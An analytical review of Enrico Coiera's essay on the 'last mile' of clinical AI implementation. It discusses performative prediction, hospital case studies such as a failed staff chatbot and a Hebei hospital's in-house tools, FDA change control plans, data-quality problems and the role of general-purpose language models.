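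An example in van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, suggests that they were right. A New Zealand heart disease model includes blood pressure medication among its predictors. For a 75-year-old smoker who takes the medication, it predicts a five-year risk of 15%. If that one entry is changed to "no medication", the predicted risk falls to 11%, as if the medication raised her risk. The likely reason is that people who take it tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include.

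Sperrin and colleagues want models to estimate what would happen to a patient if nobody intervened. In the example of the 100 patients, that risk stays at 30% however many of them the staff save, so the alerts continue. This seems to be the right quantity for deciding whom to treat, but it is difficult to estimate, because a hospital that treats nearly all its high-risk patients rarely sees what happens without treatment. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* explains that checking the predictions only against patients who received ordinary care can mislead, because the algorithm has influenced who receives extra care. The high-risk patients who don't receive it may be the ones who looked well enough to do without it.

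The same confusion can enter a model before any hospital uses it. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model intended to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. It rated patients with asthma as low risk, probably because hospitals had given them intensive care and most had recovered. Sending these patients home because of that prediction would have deprived them of the care that had lowered their risk.

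For now, a hospital whose model seems to be getting worse should probably suspect ordinary drift first, because the paradox arises only if a tool changes outcomes substantially. Few of the trials so far have shown such an effect.

### Fitting a tool into an organisation

Coiera's other reason is local context, the existing network of people, processes and technologies that a new tool has to fit. That network keeps changing, partly in response to the tool, so a tool that fits well at first may not continue to.

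Reinmund and colleagues give two small examples of a poor fit. In one eye-screening programme, staff took photographs in rooms that were not dark enough, which reduced the quality of the images. Elsewhere, a tool wrote up patients' medical histories, but doctors rarely received them because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them. A test on stored data would not have revealed either problem.

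Yeow, Cleland and colleagues (2026), in *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation*, followed a longer failure at a government hospital of about 2,000 beds in Southeast Asia. The hospital had bought a chatbot, called ChatAI in the paper, that let staff look up duty rosters, drug information and clinical guidelines on their phones. The researchers interviewed 16 people, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and the project team, and read the minutes of 19 meetings. They grouped their findings by where the hospital's goals, people, processes, technology and infrastructure had come into conflict.

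A pilot in the emergency department in 2020 and 2021 had gone well. Finding out who was on duty took 5 to 10 seconds, down from two or three minutes. The hospital-wide version went live in December 2023 and ran into trouble quickly:

- Management bought 1,000 licences for 6,000 staff and gave priority to senior doctors, many of whom had office computers and saw no need for the app.
- Each department had to upload and update its own information, which was extra work with no obvious benefit to the people doing it.
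- The pharmacy had converted its drug data from spreadsheets to PDF files to protect them. The chatbot could not read these, so it answered questions about drugs by attaching the whole file.

The project team addressed some of these problems by moving licences to junior doctors and nurses, who spend the day walking around the hospital, and by uploading material they needed. Activated licences and queries rose fourfold.

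Conditions at the hospital then changed. The agency in charge of the hospital's IT began to vet every upload and could not keep up with the requests. Around July 2024 the hospital moved its rosters, which people looked up more than anything else, to a new app. The app had no way to connect to the chatbot, and data rules would not have allowed it to anyway. Some departments had also started sharing files through another phone app that did much the same job as the chatbot. The hospital shut the chatbot down in February 2025, after less than 15 months.

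This fits Coiera's account closely, especially his point that networks keep changing. The pilot was a poor guide partly because the hospital introduced new record and file-sharing systems between 2020 and 2023. But the case is weaker evidence about clinical AI than it first appears, because the chatbot looked things up and did not diagnose anyone, and Yeow and colleagues did not measure any effect on patients. Closing the chatbot may also have been sensible, since staff had other ways to get the information and the hospital was paying for licences, hosting and support. Researchers who sort their interviews by type of misalignment will also tend to find misalignments. Successful projects presumably have some too, so a study that used the same method on a successful tool would help to show which misalignments matter.

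Macrae gathered a wider range of opinion on local knowledge when he interviewed 35 people involved with medical AI in England between 2019 and 2021. They were 17 regulators, seven developers, six clinicians, three managers and two other experts. One regulator argued that hospitals have different X-ray machines, voltages and ways of taking the image, so a system "has to be bespoke for that unit". A clinician thought it "bloody dangerous" to introduce AI without interested people on the front line. Another regulator wondered when an algorithm starts to decay, and how anyone would detect it.

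Nearly half of these people were regulators, whose job is to think about what could go wrong, and Macrae collected their concerns without measuring how often models fail. The regulator's view of X-rays also goes further than the evidence from Epic's models. The deterioration index ranked patients equally well at Michigan and Hurley, so some models do work in more than one hospital. The clinicians and regulators still give a reason to keep local staff involved even when a model works in a new hospital, because a radiographer will know that the department has changed its machine long before enough patients have used it for the change to show up in the statistics.

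## The proposed remedy, and how others used and disputed the essay

A radiographer's knowledge of the local machines would be even more useful while developers are still building the model. Coiera proposes that developers and staff work together from the beginning, an idea he takes from agile software development. Agile developers build a small version, watch people use it, change it and repeat. Under the older method, developers wrote down what users needed, built the whole program and let users test it at the end.

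For medical AI, Coiera would apply these cycles to the data and the surrounding work as well as the software. A team might train a rough model on a few months of records and show its output to the nurses on one ward before deciding what further data to collect. Ideally, he writes, AI should be "born deep within the network" where it will be used.

The approach could prevent some expensive mistakes. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Settings* (Cresswell, de Keizer and colleagues, 2024) mentions a team that built an algorithm to predict atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from heart tracings. The intended users then said the information would not change their practice. The team could have learned this from a mock-up with invented predictions before training the algorithm.

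Coiera supports the remedy only by analogy with software, but people notice a badly designed program within minutes, while a patient may take months to benefit from a medical tool or be harmed by it. A two-week cycle can show whether doctors read an alert and change a prescription, but rarely whether patients live longer. A team that works in short cycles may therefore get very good at improving the early steps of the value chain. Penda's staff worked in much this way when they cut the number of unresolved warnings, but the later trial found no clear reduction in treatment failures.

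### The cost of building locally

One large teaching hospital in Hebei Province, China, has come close to Coiera's ideal. Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, describe 18 months in which the hospital introduced three AI tools of its own:

- A chatbot asks outpatients about their symptoms and sends a summary to the doctor before the visit.
- A language model suggests treatments for specialists to discuss at cancer meetings.
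- A third model estimates the level of duloxetine, an antidepressant, in a patient's blood to help doctors choose the dose.

Because the developers worked in the hospital, they could fix problems that an outside company might never have heard about. For example, laboratory results arrived in inconsistent formats, and staff reconciled them by hand until the clinical departments, the information centre and the developers agreed on a standard. The hospital also temporarily suspended the cancer tool because clinicians were unsure what part its suggestions should play in their decisions. It then stated in writing that the suggestions were only advice. The symptom chatbot ran for over a year and completed more than 24,000 conversations in five departments.

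All this took a dedicated laboratory with three divisions and high-performance computers, which few hospitals could afford. Tian and colleagues also do not report any effects on patients' health, so the case shows that a hospital can keep its own tools running, but not that they were worth the money.

If every hospital did the same, many would pay to solve the same problems, and their solutions might not work together. The National Academy of Medicine's *The Missing Foundation* (2026) argues that most health systems already run customised infrastructure with few common patterns, which hinders innovation and coordination.

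Small hospitals also have too few patients to test a model often, a problem that money cannot solve. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs about 250 ill patients. If it sees 50 cases a year, a single test uses five years' worth of patients. It could reuse the same patients to judge each new version of the model, but it would then tend to choose the version that happened to suit those patients.

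Coiera anticipates part of this objection when he writes that finding the right balance between reusing general technology and building for local needs "will be crucial", but he doesn't say where that balance lies. Two tools described earlier are possible answers. Epic sells one sepsis model that each hospital can train further on its own patients, and Penda put a general-purpose language model inside a workflow that its own staff designed. In both cases, many users share the most expensive part, and a hospital or clinic network can manage the local work. This seems a more realistic way to follow Coiera's advice than asking every hospital to write its own algorithms.

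### Changing an approved device

Short cycles also conflict with how governments regulate medical devices. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, a study of the 168 such devices authorised in 2024, found that the most common type of review took a median of 151 days. If each update took that long to review, a developer could make about two a year.

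Congress created a way around this in December 2022. A manufacturer can now submit a "predetermined change control plan" together with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without asking again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three things in a plan:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
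- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing each change
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

The protocol must include pass marks that the manufacturer sets in advance. According to the FDA's more detailed text of December 2024, a plan can cover both manual changes and changes that the software makes automatically. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission. A plan may also allow for local differences, since manufacturers should say whether they will update every device the same way or vary the changes by clinical site or patient, according to Healthcare Dive.

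At least one company has used the mechanism. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, and the developers compared the two versions in subgroups of patients to confirm that the new one was not meaningfully worse.

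But such plans are still unusual. According to their public summaries, 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. The true figure may be higher because the summaries are often incomplete. Later years may also differ because the FDA finished its guidance only at the end of 2024.

These plans handle drift well, because a manufacturer can foresee that it will need to retrain or recalibrate a model. They help less with Coiera's larger aim of learning from the real world which problem is worth solving. A manufacturer has to describe each change in advance, so it cannot use the plan to turn its product into a different tool if it later finds that clinicians need one. It would have to discover that need before applying to the FDA, which is a good reason to involve users early. After approval, a hospital can still change much of how the device is used, such as who receives an alert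 and what they do next.

### Who cites the essay

In August 2026, the journal's page for Coiera's essay listed 70 journal articles, 6 books or policy documents and 9 conference papers that cite it. Other indexes give different counts because they cover different publications. Thirteen of the 70 articles are from 2026, so the essay is still being cited. Coiera is a co-author of five of them.

Most of the citing work is in medical informatics, research on implementation, and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. All nine conference papers come from meetings on human-computer interaction or neighbouring subjects. Some of the citations come from a fairly small circle of researchers. One of them, Tariq Osman Andersen, who works in human-computer interaction, co-wrote seven of the 85 works. A few works are on subjects far from medicine, including parcel delivery, the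 layout of data centres and farmers' decisions.

Papers that cite the essay use it in very different ways. Susanto and colleagues use Coiera's value chain to sort studies. Eysenbach's anniversary editorial only lists the essay among the journal's other papers. Tian and colleagues cite it when saying that a hospital's arrangements for accountability take shape during implementation. Coiera doesn't mention accountability; his closest remark is that a new technology may change the organisation around it. The 85 citations therefore show that the essay is well known in its field, but they are little evidence of how many researchers have tested the argument or even relied on it.

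### Trust and data quality

The list is probably also incomplete, because it omits an early response. Cabitza, Campagner and Balsano submitted their review, *Bridging the “last mile” gap between AI implementation and operation* (2020), ten weeks after Coiera's essay appeared, and their description of the last mile closely follows his abstract.

Cabitza and colleagues find two gaps in the last mile. The first is human trust. Doctors may receive good advice too late or among too many false alarms, and they may follow a machine too readily or reject it out of prejudice. The second, which the review calls "machine experience", is the difference between care as doctors experience it and the recorded data, which is all a model can learn from. Most of the review is about this second gap, which Cabitza and colleagues think developers and doctors neglect.

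They report that about 5% of medical records contain errors. Even an error rate this small can ruin the data for a rare disease. If 100 of 2,000 patients are ill, and 5% of the labels are wrong among both the ill and the well, then 95 ill patients will be labeled ill, along with 95 of the 1,900 well ones. Half of the patients labeled ill are actually well, so a perfect model would appear to have a sensitivity of only 50%. Most errors in records do less damage, since they don't change the diagnosis.

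Having several experts label each case makes the labels more accurate. Cabitza and colleagues aim for labels that are 95% accurate and say this takes at least nine raters who are each right about 85% of the time. Nine may be more than necessary, because for a yes-or-no label, a majority of five such raters would be right about 97% of the time if their mistakes were independent. In practice, experts tend to get the same difficult cases wrong, so more than five are probably needed.

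Some gaps in the data are intentional. Cabitza and colleagues cite a case in which staff left fields blank because all was well and they saw nothing to record. A developer working elsewhere might treat the blanks as missing data and guess at the values, while a nurse on the ward could quickly explain them. Part of what looks like a last-mile problem therefore belongs to Coiera's first mile, and his remedy suits it well.

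Cabitza and colleagues also suggested relieving doctors of paperwork through "digital scribes", AI systems that listen to a consultation and write the notes. Clinics now use such systems, but *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* points out that few studies have examined how a scribe's omissions and inventions affect models later trained on its notes. These errors could make the training data worse even if the scribe saves doctors time.

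### Tools that keep changing

Implementation science developed around practices such as falls-prevention programmes and drug protocols, which researchers can usually define and test before a hospital adopts them. Nilsen, Hald and Neher (2026), in *When is AI “just another innovation”?*, argue that only some AI fits this pattern. A fixed tool, such as a lung-scan reader whose model never changes, can be treated much like other medical software. An adaptive tool changes as its makers update it with new data. A generative tool, such as a chatbot, produces open-ended text, may answer similar questions differently and can take on tasks nobody planned for.

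They argue that a hospital never finishes implementing adaptive and generative tools. It needs "lifecycle stewardship", in which someone remains responsible for monitoring each tool, updating it, and withdrawing it if the risks come to outweigh the benefits.

Coiera had already made much of this argument in 2019, when he called for monitoring and recalibration and said short cycles were especially important for "dynamically changing AI". Nilsen, Hald and Neher don't cite the essay, although Nilsen co-wrote two earlier papers that do. Their main addition is the role of the vendor. Suppose a hospital carefully tests a tool that summarises patients' notes, and the vendor replaces the underlying model three months later. The hospital's results now apply to a product it no longer has, and it may have no right to inspect the new one. Even with close cooperation with local staff, the hospital would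 need a contract that requires the vendor to announce changes and allow new tests.

Cresswell and colleagues, whose subtitle is "Let Us Not Reinvent the Wheel", are more confident in existing methods and think many established ways of evaluating health software will also work for AI. Two of their examples support this view, because both failures can be explained without a special theory of AI. IBM's Watson system for cancer care added to doctors' workload and recommended treatments they considered unsafe. Babylon Health, a remote service in the UK, attracted many patients from outside the local area, which did not fit the way the health system paid for care.

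Nilsen and colleagues accept that existing frameworks can accommodate many of the problems, so the disagreement is smaller than it appears from the titles. The remaining question is mostly a practical one about money and staff. For example, a hospital that pays for a one-year project may have nobody left to notice when a tool changes in the third year.

### Institutions as the bottleneck

Two papers from 2026 argue that the main obstacle is institutional. Bian, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *The bottleneck was never data or algorithms*, address the long-standing hope that health systems will learn continuously from their own patients. They say that hospitals have invested heavily in data and technology but far less in the feedback and monitoring that would turn these into better care, and that governance and trust are "largely absent". They would redirect spending, not necessarily increase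 it, and start by hiring people who can work across all three areas.

Cabitza and colleagues go too far with the word "never" in their title, but they give good reasons to think that poor data can spoil a model. The Hebei hospital could not fully automate its drug-level tool until it had fixed its laboratory records. It fixed them by getting several departments to agree, so the case also shows why the two views are hard to separate.

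Tian and colleagues argue that hospitals mostly work out who is responsible for an AI tool through real use, as disputes over data, updates and clinical decisions force them to assign responsibility, and not before introducing the tool, as is usually advised. By their account, many AI projects stop after a pilot because a short pilot ends before these disputes arise, so the hospital never develops the ability to run the tool permanently. Their argument resembles Coiera's remedy applied to management.

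Their own case supports the idea only in part, because some important decisions did come first. The hospital set up its AI laboratory before it introduced the tools widely, and it registered the cancer tool with the national regulator before using it more broadly. The paper also covers only its authors' own hospital and doesn't compare it with projects that failed. A sensible hospital would probably decide at the start who can switch a tool off, and leave many smaller rules until it has seen how people use the tool.

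### General-purpose models and Coiera's later work

Coiera has continued to write about the difficulty of putting AI into use. In 2022 he and Liu published an article on digital scribes, the automated synthesis of research evidence, and the "translational challenges" of AI in healthcare. The next year he co-edited a special issue of a human-computer interaction journal on the challenges of medical AI in everyday use.

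In *We need to chat about artificial intelligence*, Coiera, Verspoor and Hansen (2023) discuss what large language models such as ChatGPT mean for medicine and ask how ready Australian healthcare is to respond. They observe that new breakthroughs keep forcing people to reconsider what is possible. The 2019 essay described models that developers train for one task, such as reading thyroid scans, so its argument may not all apply to large language models.

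There is a good case that general-purpose models make the last mile much shorter. A hospital no longer has to collect thousands of labelled examples for each new task, because one model can do many tasks from the start. *Bridging the gap* (2025), a guide to introducing language models safely, cites a study in which GPT-4 summarised notes for outpatient visits as completely and correctly as clinicians did, 28 times faster. Such models can also read ordinary written notes, so they depend less on every hospital filling in the same fields. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care* adds that users can adapt them through instructions and outside information instead of retraining. A clinic that dislikes how a model words its warnings could change the instruction the same day. If the models keep improving, they may also handle unfamiliar patients and muddled questions that older models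 could not.

This weakens the objection that local development costs too much. Coiera's short cycles are far more practical when a clinic can try a new version in hours. But the saving is mostly in building the tool. Each new instruction can change the model's answers, so somebody still has to check them, and a model that performs ten tasks needs testing on all ten. Easy changes could even make safety harder to maintain if staff make them faster than anyone can test them.

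The later steps of the value chain also remain obstacles. Members of the public may choose no better with a chatbot than without one, as in the Oxford study, and clinicians may not follow sound advice, as at Penda. A better model than either study used might ask patients the right questions or give clinicians fewer unnecessary warnings, which could close much of the gap. It would help less when a clinician agrees with the advice but lacks the time, the drug or a specialist to refer the patient to.

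In late 2025, few clinical AI technologies had been adopted at scale, and local decision-makers often lacked the skills and guidance to judge them, according to Hogg, Gunatilleke and Maniatopoulos (2025) in *Place-based evidence for clinical artificial intelligence implementation*. General-purpose models may eventually lead to wider adoption, but they make the lack of skills and guidance more important, since a hospital that can put one model to dozens of uses has to decide which of them are worthwhile.
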